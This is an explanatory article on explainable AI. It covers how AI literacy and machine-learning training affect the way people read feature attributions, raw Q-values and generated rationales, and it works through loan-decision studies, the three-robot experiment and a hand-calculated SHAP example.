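# How AI literacy and machine-learning training change the way people read model explanations

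## What explanations show and why training might matter

Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI) is the part of computer science concerned with showing people why an AI system gave a particular output. Many current systems reach their answers through too many small calculations for anyone to follow, so an XAI method gives a shorter account, such as a ranking of the inputs that counted most or a few sentences of reasons. There is also a legal reason to explain outputs. Ma (2024), in *Towards Human-centered Design of Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, cites the European data-protection rules, which entitle people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in automated decisions about them. The people who receive such information differ greatly in what they know about AI, and researchers have begun to ask whether those who know more read it better and whether teaching would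 help the rest.

In *Expl(AI)ned*, Bauer, von Zahn and Hinz (2021) describe a bank's loan officer deciding whether to lend to an applicant. She can see his age, credit history and occupation, along with a model's prediction that he will not repay. The bank's explanation tool attributes the prediction mainly to his age and gender. Tools of this sort often draw a coloured bar for each input. The colour shows whether the input counted for or against the prediction, and the length shows how much.

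Anyone can understand some of what those bars show, without training in machine learning or statistics. In *Preference for Explainable AI* (Chan, 2026), participants acted as loan officers on real $10,000 loans, with an AI's predictions of default. When the explanations showed that the AI penalised non-White or female borrowers, participants became more likely to override its recommendation, even though following it would have maximised profit. The remaining question is what else an officer who knows some machine learning could see in the bars.

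Less obviously, the bars describe the model's calculation for only one applicant, and age may weigh heavily for him and hardly at all for the next person. The model also learned from past loans, so a long bar for age could reflect whom the bank chose to lend to years ago. And two identical charts can represent different rules. SHAP, a common method that borrows a formula from game theory, adds the inputs one at a time in every possible order and averages the change each one makes. Suppose bank A denies a loan only if the amount is too large and the income is too low, and an applicant has both problems. Whichever input is added second triggers the denial, so each gets an average share of 0.5. Bank B denies a loan if either condition holds. There, whichever input is added first triggers the denial, and each again gets 0.5. The applicant could win approval at bank A by fixing one problem but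 would have to fix both at bank B.

*Explaining Data-Driven Decisions made by AI Systems* (2020) works through a case like bank A's and compares two credit denials with similar attributions. Only one change, a smaller loan, appeared on both lists of changes that would have reversed the denials. An officer who relied on the attribution bars alone could easily give a rejected customer the wrong advice.

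Misreadings of this kind can persist after the decision is made. Bauer and colleagues ran an online game in which participants acted as investors and chose whether to lend ten monetary units to borrowers who might not repay them. Some saw only an AI's prediction, and others also saw how much each borrower characteristic had contributed to it. Those who saw the contributions shifted their own weighting of the characteristics towards the model's. Their beliefs about what makes a good borrower also changed, but unevenly, which the researchers interpret as confirmation bias, the tendency to accept mainly what fits one's existing views.

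### Three kinds of explanation

The loan officer's bars are a *feature attribution*, an explanation that scores how much each input contributed to one model output. For example, steady income might get +0.30, a clean repayment record +0.15 and loan size −0.10.

*Raw numbers* are figures from inside the model or from its testing, shown without commentary. A credit model might display "will repay 0.82, will not repay 0.18". Ma counts such confidence figures as explanations, but acknowledges that they do not directly show how or why the model made its prediction. They are meant to help the user decide whether to rely on the prediction.

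A *generated rationale* is an explanation that a model produces in ordinary language, such as "I recommend approval because the applicant has held the same job for six years and has never missed a payment."

A *counterfactual explanation*, which is closely related to an attribution, gives the change in the input that would change the output. A rejected applicant usually wants this kind of explanation because it shows how to get approved.

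Real screens show explanations alongside other information about the prediction. *Exploring the Impact of Explainable AI and Cognitive Capabilities on Users' Decisions* (2025) describes an experiment in which people accepted or rejected loan requests, eight for practice and eight in the main session. One group worked alone. Another saw the model's prediction with its confidence and accuracy. Four other groups saw the same figures plus one type of explanation: the three most similar applicants, a Shapley contribution for every attribute, a rule, or three counterfactual versions of the applicant. Because everyone who saw attributions also saw the figures, only a comparison with the figures-only group can isolate the effect of the attributions.

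Generated rationales take the most background knowledge to read carefully, because they are the least closely tied to the model. Ehsan and Riedl (2020), in *Human-centered Explainable AI*, describe them as text written as if a human had taken the action and voiced their thoughts while doing so, and gave up an accurate view of the decision process in exchange for speed. Their system commented on an AI agent playing *Frogger*, a video game in which a frog crosses a road and a river. The agent chose its moves based on a seven-by-seven window of squares. One version of the commentary generator used the same window, while another could use the whole screen, including things the agent had no access to. For the same step to the right, the narrow version cited cars to the left and in front. The wide version gave the more strategic reason that a central position leaves more time to react to traffic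 from either side. Viewers tended to prefer the detailed commentary. Someone who knows how such text is generated has grounds to ask whether that reason could have influenced the agent's move.

Banks have a practical reason to put model explanations into words, because numerical attributions in credit risk are hard to communicate to non-technical colleagues. Geng, Liu and colleagues (2026) start from this problem in *Could Large Language Models work as Post-hoc Explainability Tools*. They tried using large language models, the technology behind chatbots, to turn a ranking of the important features into prose, and also to produce explanations themselves. An auditor can at least compare the prose in the first case with the ranking behind it.

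### Who counts as trained

*AI background* means technical training or work in AI or machine learning, such as taking courses or building models. *AI literacy* is broader and means the knowledge and skill, at any level, to understand, use and judge AI systems.

Most researchers cite the definition of AI literacy in Long and Magerko's *What is AI Literacy?* (2020), which draws on about 150 documents, from university syllabi to opinion polls. It defines AI literacy as "a set of competencies that enables individuals to critically evaluate AI technologies", to communicate and work with AI effectively, and to use it as a tool at home, online and at work. Long and Magerko list seventeen competencies, a few of which bear directly on explanations, such as recognising how computers reason and make decisions, and knowing not to take data at face value. They leave out programming because, they argue,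 most people who deal with AI will never need to program it. A person can therefore have considerable AI literacy without a background in AI.

*AI Literacy in K-12 and Higher Education* (2025), a review, calls this framework the most influential one and adds that several earlier reviews found "AI literacy" hard to define. *The AI Literacy Heptagon* (2025) argues that the older definitions leave out practical integration skills and knowledge of law and regulation. The breadth of the term matters when testing whether AI literacy helps people read explanations, because a course could cover privacy law and the ethics of hiring software, and justifiably be called AI literacy, without teaching what a bar in an attribution chart means.

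Subject knowledge is something else again. Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2023), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, gave AI predictions to professional radiologists and found no improvement in their performance on average, whereas additional contextual information did help. A radiologist may read scans superbly and know no machine learning. The reverse confusion is just as easy to fall into, because subject knowledge alone changes what people get from an explanation. *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026) grouped users by how well they could solve the problem themselves:

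- Those who knew how to solve it were most accurate when they saw the AI's solution with no explanation at all.
- Those with some familiarity did best when the explanation gave points for and against the answer. Among the explanations on offer, a summary of the model's reasoning served them worst.
- Those who had no idea how to solve it did better with explanations than without.

An experiment that compared engineers with nurses on mathematical problems would probably be measuring mathematical ability, even if it credited the engineers' better judgement to their AI training.

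General skill with numbers overlaps with AI literacy but is distinct from it. An accountant knows what 82 per cent means, but that knowledge is not enough to tell whether a model that displays 82 per cent is right 82 times in 100. That depends on how the model was developed. Ma points out that developers usually estimate accuracy on a validation set, a batch of examples kept apart for checking the model, and that the model's performance on new cases can differ.

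Suresh, Gomez and colleagues (2021), in *Beyond Expertise and Roles*, argue against placing people on a single scale from novice to expert. They separate formal knowledge (the mathematics behind a model), instrumental knowledge (familiarity with the tools) and personal knowledge (tricks of the trade and lived experience). Each kind can concern machine learning, the subject at hand or the wider setting. Some knowledge carries over from one field to another. For example, medical practitioners in one interview study wanted an "AI primer", but they already understood from working with other clinical technology that a model's output would not be perfect.

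Experiments are cruder than this. They generally sort people in one of four ways:

- By courses taken or other experience. He, Aishwarya and Gadiraju (2025), in *Is Conversational XAI All You Need?*, asked participants about prior experience with machine learning before the task began; 22.5 per cent had some background.
- By job. *One Explanation Does Not Fit All* (2019), which presents a toolkit of explanation methods, sorts users by what their role requires. Its loan officer wants to know why the model recommends approval or denial and how similar applicants compare.
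- By screening test, which yields *tested literacy*, a score on questions that have right answers. *Objective Measurement of AI Literacy* (2025) presents one such instrument, AICOS.
- By questionnaire, which yields *self-rated literacy*, the level that people report for themselves. *MAILS* (2023) is an example, and self-ratings need not agree with test scores.

People with the same job title may have spent ten years building models or managing those who do. Two studies of "experts" can therefore disagree simply because they recruited different people.

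### What the studies measure

| Outcome | Meaning | Typical measure |
|---|---|---|
| Perceived understanding | How well users say they understand a system | Ratings on a scale |
| Objective understanding | How many factual questions about a system or its display users answer correctly | Naming the inputs that counted most; predicting the output for a new case |
| Trust | The attitude that a system will help its user in an uncertain situation | Ratings on a scale |
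| Over-reliance | Accepting an AI output that is wrong | Share of wrong outputs that users accept |
| Under-reliance | Rejecting an AI output that is right | Share of right outputs that users reject |
| Discernment | Accepting right outputs more often than wrong ones | The gap between the two acceptance rates |

Trust in a model can rise while understanding of it falls. Suppose the loan officer works with bar charts for a month. She rates her trust in the model at 3 out of 5 and can name two of the three inputs that usually matter most. The bank then replaces the charts with friendly paragraphs. Her trust rises to 4 because the paragraphs sound sensible, but she can now name only one of the three inputs. Researchers who measured only her trust would count the change as a success.

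In an experiment by He and colleagues, 306 participants each made ten loan decisions, first alone and then with the chance to change their minds after seeing an AI's advice. The AI was right 70 per cent of the time. Participants' final decisions agreed with it in 74 per cent of cases when they had no explanation tool, and in 89 per cent when a chatbot built on a large language model explained the advice. When participants started out right and the AI was wrong, the rate at which they kept the right answer was 0.57 without an explanation tool and 0.11 with the chatbot. Of all the groups given explanations, the chatbot group was also the worst at naming the features that drove the model. Its general trust ratings did not change significantly, so a trust questionnaire would not have detected most of the increase in reliance.

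Studies still commonly rely on participants' own ratings. *Can AI Help Explain AI?* (2026) reports that adding text from a language model to explanatory charts raised perceived understanding and perceived trust among 128 participants. Those with a master's degree or higher gained about as much in perceived understanding as the rest. These ratings show how people felt, but not whether they understood more. *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (2026) argues for measuring understanding directly, since a change in how well people and AI perform together may come from a shift in trust rather than comprehension.

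Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 experiments and found that they measured reliance on AI in several ways. The oldest measure counts a person as over-relying when she accepts the AI's wrong answer, even if she would have made the same mistake alone. That is one reason most of the experiments now record a person's decision before showing the AI's advice.

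Discernment means accepting correct recommendations and rejecting incorrect ones. An officer who accepts every recommendation from a model that is right 70 per cent of the time will also be right 70 per cent of the time, but she shows no discernment. An officer who rejects every recommendation shows only *caution*, a general unwillingness to accept AI outputs, whether right or wrong.

People without special training can, to some extent, tell good AI advice from bad. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), participants assessed claims with an AI's help and followed its advice far more often when it was correct (partial eta squared 0.50). One participant wrote, "Sometimes by reading the explanations I could spot errors in the AI's logic." But participants could also see the evidence, and many compared the explanation against it, so the experiment does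 not separate skill at reading explanations from skill at reading evidence.

### The argument for teaching

The case for teaching people to read explanations rests on four premises:

1. An explanation looks different when the model is right and when it is wrong.
2. A person with AI training can read the difference.
3. Such people do read it, and do not fall back on *heuristics*, mental shortcuts that take the place of working something out.
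4. A short lesson can give others enough of the skill.

If all four premises hold, teaching AI literacy improves discernment. But it could also improve discernment in other ways. For example, a lesson might warn people that models do badly on unusual applicants, and they might then check those applications more closely without reading the explanations. Refuting a premise would therefore undermine this argument without showing that its conclusion is false.

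Research on lending offers some evidence that explanations carry signs of error. *The Power of Disagreement* reports a field experiment in which human evaluators assessed loan applications with an algorithm, sometimes seeing its rationale and sometimes not. Contradictions in the algorithm's reasoning prompted evaluators to disagree with it and helped them do so at the right times. Tian Lu, who worked on the study, explains in Arizona State University's *Keeping tabs on the algorithm* (2026) that showing the rationale did not substantially increase the number of disagreements, but evaluators overrode the algorithm more selectively and with better results. Too much disagreement made decisions worse.

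Explanations may not always contain those signs. An attribution method divides up the model's output with the same arithmetic whether a denial is mistaken or sound. Raees and Papangelis also note that a correct prediction can come with an incorrect explanation, and an incorrect prediction with a correct one, so an odd-looking rationale doesn't prove that the answer is wrong. If the most skilled readers available, given plenty of time, sorted right outputs from wrong ones no better with explanations than without them, the premise that explanations contain usable signs would fail, and training would have no signs to teach. It is also possible that the signs exist but only a lending expert can spot them, because they lie in a mismatch between the explanation and the applicant.

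To test whether AI training gives people the ability to find errors, a study has to compare people with and without it who know equally much about the subject. If the trained group does no better even when both groups are told to look for errors and paid for finding them, then training does not give people that ability. Such evidence is scarce, partly because researchers seldom recruit the right people. Of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, 20 used lay participants. The kind of training may also matter. Someone who has debugged models for years might notice a suspicious attribution that a student who has just finished a course on optimisation would miss.

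People who can find flaws in an explanation don't always look for them, so the case for training also depends on whether they use the skill. An engineer who could find the flaw in a rationale may still accept it at the end of a long day, or take a display full of figures as a sign that somebody has been careful. Wording can also prompt mental shortcuts. Long and Magerko cite research in which people judged a system more intelligent when it gave a reason such as "it seemed like something you would enjoy" than when it gave a percentage. People may also have a motive to avoid explanations. When bonuses in Chan's experiment depended on repayment, participants sought out the AI's predictions but avoided its explanations, apparently because they preferred not to know about the discrimination. More technical training would not obviously change that. Researchers could test whether trained people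 leave their skill unused by comparing those asked to look for errors with those simply working through their cases, to see whether the second group misses errors that the first group catches.

The natural test of the short lesson is to give it to a random half of the participants and then show everyone a mixture of right and wrong outputs. The premise fails if the lesson doesn't widen the gap between how often people accept right outputs and how often they accept wrong ones. This includes the case where people reject more of both by the same amount, which would look like progress in a study that measured only over-reliance. The lesson's effect could also fade after an afternoon or be limited to the type of chart it taught, and either result would be little better than failure for a bank deciding whether to train its loan officers.

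## Numbers shown as explanations

The case for teaching assumes that people who can read an explanation will do so rather than fall back on mental shortcuts. An experiment with three simulated robots challenges that assumption. The idea behind the experiment goes back to Ehsan and Riedl, who noticed hints in a case study that people familiar with the technical side of computing reacted to explanations differently from everyone else, with marked differences in confidence and understandability. They suggested showing the same explanation to two related groups, such as a self-driving car's engineers and its riders.

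In *The Who in XAI* (CHI 2024, first posted in 2021), Ehsan, Passi and colleagues compared people with and without an AI background. They concluded that both groups had "unwarranted faith in numbers", for different reasons and to different degrees.

### Three robots and two groups

Participants imagined that they were space explorers stuck under a protective dome on another planet. Their only supplies were in a distant depot, beyond a field of rolling boulders and a river of lava. Robots went to fetch the supplies while the explorers could only watch on video. Each participant saw six videos, in which the robots sometimes succeeded and sometimes failed.

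All three robots made identical sequences of moves, because a single trained program chose the moves for all of them. Only the commentary differed:

- The *reason-giving robot* explained in everyday language why it was moving or waiting. A neural translation model, of a kind that learns from human explanations, wrote these generated rationales. Some were jokes, such as "I'm not just winning at life, I'm biwinning!"
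- The *action-naming robot* announced each move and nothing more, for example "I will move right".
- The *numeric robot* displayed raw figures from the program that chose the moves. The researchers did not tell participants what the figures were, or which figure belonged to which action.

Ehsan and colleagues intended only the reason-giving robot to justify its moves. They included the other two as baselines, which they expected to have little or no value as explanations.

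One group was 96 undergraduates in an AI course at a large American university. Students usually take the course in their third year, and this group had already taken exams on the type of learning that the robots used. The other group was 83 people from Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small paid jobs. The researchers separated the groups with a five-question test of programming and AI, self-ratings of knowledge, and a question about past AI classes. The students averaged 4.73 out of 5 on the test and the crowd workers 0.91. Crowd workers also had to report no knowledge of programming or AI. Everyone was 25 or younger, and the groups did not differ significantly in age or education.

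After the videos, participants ranked the robots on five qualities: how understandable their explanations were, how much confidence they inspired, how intelligent they seemed, how friendly they seemed, and how much they deserved a second chance after failing. The researchers allowed no ties and asked for a written reason after each ranking.

### What the numbers meant

The robots' program learned by reinforcement learning, which is trial and error guided by rewards and penalties. It used a simple version called tabular Q-learning, which keeps a table with one number, a *Q-value*, for every action in every situation. The Q-value estimates how much reward the program will get if it takes that action now and acts as well as it can afterwards. Once trained, the program looks up its current situation and takes the action with the highest Q-value.

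During training, the program revises the relevant number after every move:

new Q = old Q + α × (r + γ × best next Q − old Q)

Here *r* is the reward for the move just made, and "best next Q" is the highest Q-value in the robot's new situation. The discount γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. The learning rate α sets how far the old estimate shifts towards the new evidence.

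Suppose reaching the supplies gives a reward of 10, hitting a boulder or lava gives −10 and ends the mission, and any other step gives −1. Let γ be 0.9 and α be 0.5. Moving right puts the robot next to the supplies, where the best action is already worth 10. Each visit therefore moves the estimate for "right" halfway toward −1 + 0.9 × 10 = 8. Starting from 0, the estimate is 4 after one visit, 6 after two and 7 after three, and it approaches 8 with further visits.

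If the table gives "up" a value of −10, there are at least two possible reasons. A boulder may fill the square above, so that moving there gives an immediate reward of −10. Or the square above may be a platform floating in the lava. Stepping on to it gives a reward of only −1, but the platform then drifts off and every move from it ends in the lava, so "up" is worth −1 + 0.9 × (−10) = −10.

Either way, the display shows 8 for "right" and −10 for "up", and the robot goes right. A reader who knows what the numbers mean can see which action the robot prefers and by how much. But nobody can tell from them whether the danger is a boulder or a drifting platform, because the update rule combines the immediate penalty and the later consequences into one number and stores neither separately. Ehsan and colleagues make the same point about their own display, whose numbers cannot show why the agent came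 to value one action above another because the agent does not retain that information.

Participants had even less information. In one scene, the numeric robot stood still beside five long decimals, numbered 0 to 4, with no words.

### How the groups ranked the robots

Both groups ranked the reason-giving robot first overall. With the groups and the five qualities combined, its odds of receiving a higher rank were 5.5 times those of the action-naming robot, and the action-naming robot's odds were 2.66 times those of the numeric robot. The rankings were less uniform for individual qualities. In the table, "level" means that the researchers' paired comparisons found no statistically significant difference.

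| Quality | Students with an AI background | Crowd workers without one |
|---|---|---|
| Understandability | Reasons, then actions, then numbers | Reasons and actions level, numbers last |
| Confidence | Reasons first, actions and numbers level | Reasons and actions level, numbers last |
| Intelligence | Reasons, then numbers, then actions | All three level |
| Friendliness | Reasons, then actions, then numbers | Reasons, then actions, then numbers |
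| Second chance | Reasons first, actions and numbers level | Reasons and actions level, numbers last |

The students' odds of ranking the numeric robot higher were about 2.15 times those of the crowd workers. This is a smaller difference in probability than it may sound. If a crowd worker had a 25 per cent chance of placing the numeric robot above last (odds of 1 to 3), a student would have a chance of about 42 per cent (odds of 2.15 to 3). The gap was widest for understandability, where the students' odds were nearly 9 times as high, which is unsurprising since they had just studied reinforcement learning.

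Even so, the students ranked the numeric robot last over all five qualities, though by a much smaller margin than the crowd workers did. The odds favoured the action-naming robot over the numeric one by 1.6 to 1 among students and 6.9 to 1 among crowd workers.

Intelligence was the only quality on which the students rated the robot that gave numbers above the one that simply stated its actions. Ehsan and colleagues find this striking because the same students judged the numeric robot harder to understand. The researchers think the students gave the robot credit for something they could not follow.

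The students may also have been marking down the action-naming robot's "I will move right" as much as marking up the numbers. The two groups did not differ significantly in how they ranked the numeric robot's intelligence, but the students ranked the action-naming robot lower than the other group did. Because the ranking allowed no ties, one robot could rise only if another fell. One student wrote, correctly, that the action-naming robot gave no explanation at all. Anyone who can program also knows that printing a fixed sentence takes little code.

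Each participant gave fifteen ranks, three robots on five qualities, and Ehsan and colleagues describe no adjustment for these repeated ranks in the regression that compares the groups. If they made none, its p-values are probably too small. The regression and the paired comparisons also give different results in places. Crowd workers showed no preference on intelligence in the paired comparisons, but in the regression they ranked the reason-giving robot above both others. The larger differences between the groups would probably remain under a stricter analysis, but some of the borderline ones might not.

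### Two routes to the same faith

The written reasons show how much people valued the numbers, which the rankings cannot show. Two of the researchers sorted these comments into themes, first separately and then together.

Many students took the numbers as a sign that an algorithm was at work. One admitted not understanding the numeric robot's method but could see that it was doing some mathematics, and saw no sign that the action-naming robot was making decisions. Another said that "under-the-hood math" made the robot more trustworthy. But the same algorithm drove all three robots, so the numbers were not evidence that the numeric robot's method was better or more algorithmic than the others'.

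Students also expected to use the numbers to debug the robot after a failure or to predict its next move, and several linked this to their course. One wrote that engineers want to fix things and that numbers, unlike language, are concrete and can be manipulated. Only a small minority worked out that the figures 0 to 4 stood for actions and that the robot took the one with the highest value. Even fewer guessed that the values measured expected reward.

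Some crowd workers reached a similar opinion because they could not understand the numbers, whereas the students were impressed because they felt they almost could. "Because I could not understand [its] output, I deemed it to be intelligent," one worker wrote. Other workers associated numbers with precision, and text with vagueness and personal opinion.

Ehsan and colleagues offer two accounts of these reactions. The first draws on dual-process theory, which distinguishes fast, automatic thinking from slow, deliberate thinking. Designers of explanations tend to assume that people will study them deliberately, but people often rely on heuristics, or rules of thumb. On this account, the students' rule was that mathematics means logic and logic means intelligence, and they learned it from experience in which paying attention to numbers had usually been worthwhile. The crowd workers' rule was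 that anything too hard to follow must be clever.

The second account is *appropriation*, which means using a technology in ways its designers never planned. The students wanted to diagnose faults and saw the numbers as useful for that. The crowd workers wanted reassurance and found it in the action-naming robot, which the designers had meant as a neutral baseline. When the robot said it would go right and then did, they took this as a sign that the system was stable. Some also took its brevity for self-assurance.

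The two accounts imply different remedies. If quick thinking is to blame, slowing people down should help. If people bring their own purposes to an explanation, they may misuse it however long they think, and would need to learn what it can and cannot do. The experiment does not distinguish between the two accounts. The researchers did not measure how quickly people formed their opinions, and participants wrote their reasons after ranking, so some comments may justify choices made on other grounds. The paper also reports how common each view was only in words such as "many" and "a few", so it is unclear whether most students held the faith the researchers describe or only those quoted did.

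### What the comparison can support

The study cannot show that AI training makes people overrate numbers, because it did not assign participants to study AI. The students had chosen a technical subject and, unlike the crowd workers, could program. They were probably more at ease with mathematics, and people who like numbers may be drawn to AI courses. The students also came from a university, and the crowd workers from a website for paid tasks. Matching on age and education removes none of these differences.

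Ehsan and colleagues acknowledge most of this. They call the design quasi-experimental, say that the groups may still differ in other ways, such as familiarity with technology, and recommend a randomised trial. They defend the stark contrast between the groups as a first step before finer comparisons, such as by years of experience. They chose students over working engineers because professional habits begin to form in training. The crowd workers stood in for the ordinary users of systems that the students might one day build.

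*Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) attributes many of the inconsistencies between experiments on explanations to differences in what the participants knew. It recommends that researchers report participants' knowledge of AI, of the subject and of data analysis separately, since most do not report all three. The robot experiment has a similar problem, because it did not separate knowledge of AI from skill with data.

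Participants in the experiment also did not choose a robot to send or make any other decision, and no money depended on their judgement. Over-reliance in the strict sense could not occur because there was no wrong output for them to accept. A person might call a robot intelligent and still decline to follow it.

The rankings contain no clear errors either. The three robots behaved identically and so were equally capable, but the rules required participants to rank them based on the robots' explanations, so every order was equally wrong. The evidence that faith in numbers was *unwarranted* comes entirely from the comments, where participants gave reasons that the display could not support.

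By the same standard, participants put far more unwarranted faith in words. The students ranked the reason-giving robot as more intelligent than the other two, although all three ran the same program and a separate model had written its reasons. People in both groups liked it. They said it seemed to include them in its thinking, and some wanted it to succeed. Ehsan and colleagues treat this mostly as a success, because they built the robot to convey the purpose of each move to people without technical knowledge. They do not show that its reasons were accurate, which matters more now that language models produce written explanations.

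The display also limits the conclusion. Five long, unlabelled decimals are close to the worst possible numerical explanation. The researchers left the labels off on purpose, to see whether people would make sense of the numbers anyway. Few real products show numbers this way, so the result is weak evidence about how people would read a loan screen that shows "82 per cent likely to repay". Ehsan and colleagues claim only *transferability*, meaning that the findings should carry over to other settings to the extent that the users and context are alike. They suggest, for example, that the same habits may help explain why data scientists over-trust numerical attribution charts.

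### Were the students partly right?

The students mainly claimed that the numbers could help them debug the robot, which is true if the numbers are labeled. Suppose the robot in the earlier example walks into the lava. If the table gave that move a value of 6, the robot had learned something false. If the table gave it −10, the robot had learned correctly, and the fault is in the code that turns values into moves. An engineer would need the Q-values to know whether to check the learning or that code.

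A reader can also check the numbers from successive steps against each other. "Right" was worth 8 because the best action in the next square was worth 10. If the robot moves right and the next display shows a best value of only 3, then "right" should have been worth −1 + 0.9 × 3 = 1.7, so the two estimates are inconsistent. One student thought that taking notes with pen and paper would reveal something in the numerical patterns. This was a reasonable idea, though the student would also have needed the labels, the rewards and the discount.

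Much of what the students wrote was also conditional. One said that the numbers would be the most useful output for debugging "if I were to understand what that numbers mean", which is a fair description of Q-values. If the students made a mistake, it was to credit the robot already for a use that depended on information nobody had given them.

Ehsan and colleagues distinguish *functional* understanding, knowing what an action is for, from *mechanistic* understanding, knowing how the system produced it. They accept that mechanistic understanding can help with debugging, and suggest a display that gives the reason in words and lets the user unfold the Q-values underneath. They also cite fieldwork in which business analysts read a model's accuracy score as simply good or bad, while data scientists read it in terms of different types of error, such as false alarms and missed cases.

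Other researchers have tried to make Q-values more informative. *xSRL* (2024) describes a system that uses two values, one for progress on the task and one for risk. These can separate a dangerous move from one that only wastes time, though they would still not distinguish the boulder from the drifting platform. The researchers told participants in lay terms what Q-values are before showing them any explanations. They then asked questions that, unlike the robot rankings, have right answers, such as what the agent would probably do, why it had chosen an action, and whether it would reach its goal safely.

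Researchers could test the students' claim directly by showing people a failing agent and asking what went wrong. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Agents Using World Models* (2025) describes a randomised experiment of this type with 70 participants, 37 of whom received explanations. The explanations came from a model of the agent's surroundings and were meant to help people without AI expertise. The design is useful here because it measures whether people recognise the cause of a failure separately from whether they trust the agent or are satisfied with it. Nobody seems to have run the equivalent test on AI students with labelled and unlabelled Q-values.

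### Explainability pitfalls

Two members of the team had already named this kind of harm in *Explainability Pitfalls* (2021), which defines pitfalls as unanticipated negative effects of AI explanations that appear even when nobody intends to manipulate users. The paper distinguishes them from *dark patterns*, design tricks that deceive people on purpose, such as a subscription page that hides the cancel button. In the journal version, *Explainability pitfalls* (2024), Ehsan and Riedl argue that making this distinction is a first step towards strategies for adopting explanations safely.

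The numeric robot is the main example. Its designers did not mean to fool anyone and expected the figures to mean little to people, yet some participants came away more impressed. If good intentions do not prevent this effect, asking designers about their intentions will not detect it, and researchers have to test how people actually read the display. That argument is persuasive, but it is less clear that the experiment shows harm, because it measured impressions and did not study decisions in which a false impression could do damage.

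The difference between a pitfall and a dark pattern depends on what the designer knows. A bank might add a row of unexplained decimals to its loan screen because an engineer thought more information was better. If the bank later kept the decimals because it had learned that they made loan officers more trusting, the same screen would become a dark pattern.

Ehsan and colleagues propose several remedies, which differ mainly in when they act:

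- *While someone is deciding.* Prompts or short delays, known as cognitive forcing functions, interrupt a quick judgement. Putting numbers and words side by side might do the same for people with an AI background, by making them notice how little the numbers say.
- *Beforehand, through practice.* People with an AI background could work through simulations in which some of the robot's numbers are faulty. People without one could see examples of impenetrable numbers that turn out to be gibberish.
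- *In the design of the system.* "Seamful" explanations show where a system's limits lie. A lending officer who knows that a model learned from North American data and now runs in South Asia might overrule it when it rejects a wealthy farmer with an unusual source of income.
- *In AI degrees.* Courses in critical data studies and human-centred data science could make students aware of their own biases before they start building systems for others.

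The researchers look for a balance between heuristics and deliberation, because making people deliberate over everything tires them and lowers their satisfaction. All four proposals change the aim of explanations from winning acceptance to prompting reflection. The researchers expect organisations that adopt AI with this aim to be less inclined to pursue growth at any cost.

The paper tests none of these remedies. Showing people examples of meaningless numbers could easily backfire, because after seeing enough of them they may come to distrust sound numbers too. A trainer would have to check that they still accept good figures. For the students, the simplest remedy, labeling the numbers and stating what they leave out, may be more promising. Ehsan and colleagues suspect that knowing how little Q-values explain might have kept the students from seeing so much diagnostic value in them.

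### Later tests

No one appears to have directly replicated the robot experiment. Several later studies address parts of it, with mixed results.

Labelled numbers seem to do better than unlabelled ones. In *Uncertainty Awareness and Trust in Explainable AI* (2025), participants compared two machine-learning models using percentage figures. On every questionnaire item, they trusted the model with the better figures more, as they should. The evidence is modest because the researchers treated the comparison as a baseline and did not use an established trust scale for it. Still, it suggests that missing labels were part of the problem with the numeric robot.

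*Preliminary Quantitative Study on Explainability and Trust in AI Systems* (2025) offers evidence against the idea that people with a technical background are easier to mislead. Participants made fifteen loan decisions with each of two AI systems. Average trust ratings rose from 2.98 without an explanation to 4.22 with an interactive one. Novices responded most to the mere presence of an explanation, while experts' trust matched how good each system was. However, the study measured trust through ratings, and its explanations were not raw numbers.

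The most useful later study of decisions is *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (Spillner, Ringe and colleagues, 2025), which asked people to predict whether university students would graduate or drop out. They made a first choice, saw the AI's suggestion, and then made a final choice. The AI was right in 11 of 15 cases. Some participants saw no explanation, and others saw which facts about the student had counted most toward the suggestion, shown as highlighting in a table, a bar chart or written text. All three formats carried the same information. The analysis included 283 people.

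When the AI disagreed with people's first choice, text and bar-chart explanations both made them much more likely to change their minds. The effect of text was significantly weaker for people who reported experience with AI. Spillner and colleagues also analysed the cases where the first choice was right and the AI was wrong. In these cases, people without AI experience gave up their correct answer most often with text explanations (73.3 per cent). People with AI experience did so most often with bar charts (59.0 per cent, compared with 36.9 per cent for text).

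This looks like the robot result repeated in decision-making, with a technical audience drawn to a quantitative display and a lay audience to prose. The bar charts did not help people with AI experience tell good advice from bad. These people switched to a *correct* suggestion in only 53.0 per cent of cases, less often than to a wrong one. But the evidence is thin. Only 63 people saw bar charts, and the researchers describe the split between right and wrong advice without formally testing the subgroups. Their statistical model covered all disagreements together, and in it AI experience did not significantly change the effect of bar charts. Bars with labelled features are also much easier to read than anonymous decimals.

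Spillner and colleagues measured how closely people looked, which the robot experiment did not. In the second round, they hid an instruction to pick the wrong answer inside one explanation. Of the participants who had passed an ordinary attention check, 87 per cent missed it. The AI had agreed with their first choice in that case, so they had little reason to read on. Across the study, people spent less than five seconds on the AI's advice in 44.8 per cent of cases, though their final answers were no less accurate when they were quick. Such brief looks are more consistent with the heuristic account than with careful study. AI experience made no significant difference to how long people spent.

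## Feature attributions read by specialists and by lay users

In the student drop-out experiment, people with AI experience gave up correct answers most often when they saw labelled bars, even though that format ought to suit them. Unless we know what a correct reading looks like, it is hard to tell whether they misread the charts or simply trusted them. A small example can show a correct reading.

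### An attribution worked by hand

Suppose a lender's model gives applicants, on average, a 0.50 chance of repaying, which is the *baseline*. One applicant has a steady income and a clean repayment record, and wants a large loan. The model gives her a 0.85 chance. An attribution divides the 0.35 difference among those three facts.

SHAP works out what the model would predict if it had only some of the facts. It fills in the missing ones with values from other applicants, many times over, and averages the outputs. Suppose it gets these figures:

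| Facts the model has | Average output |
|---|---|
| None | 0.50 |
| Income | 0.75 |
| Record | 0.65 |
| Loan size | 0.35 |
| Income and record | 0.90 |
| Income and loan size | 0.70 |
| Record and loan size | 0.50 |
| All three | 0.85 |

Income raises the output by 0.25 if it enters before loan size and by 0.35 if it enters afterwards, because in this model a steady income matters more when the loan is large. Each case covers three of the six possible orders, so income gets the average, +0.30. The repayment record adds 0.15 in every order. Loan size takes away 0.15 if it enters before income and 0.05 if it enters afterwards, which averages −0.10. The chart therefore shows:

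0.50 + 0.30 + 0.15 − 0.10 = 0.85

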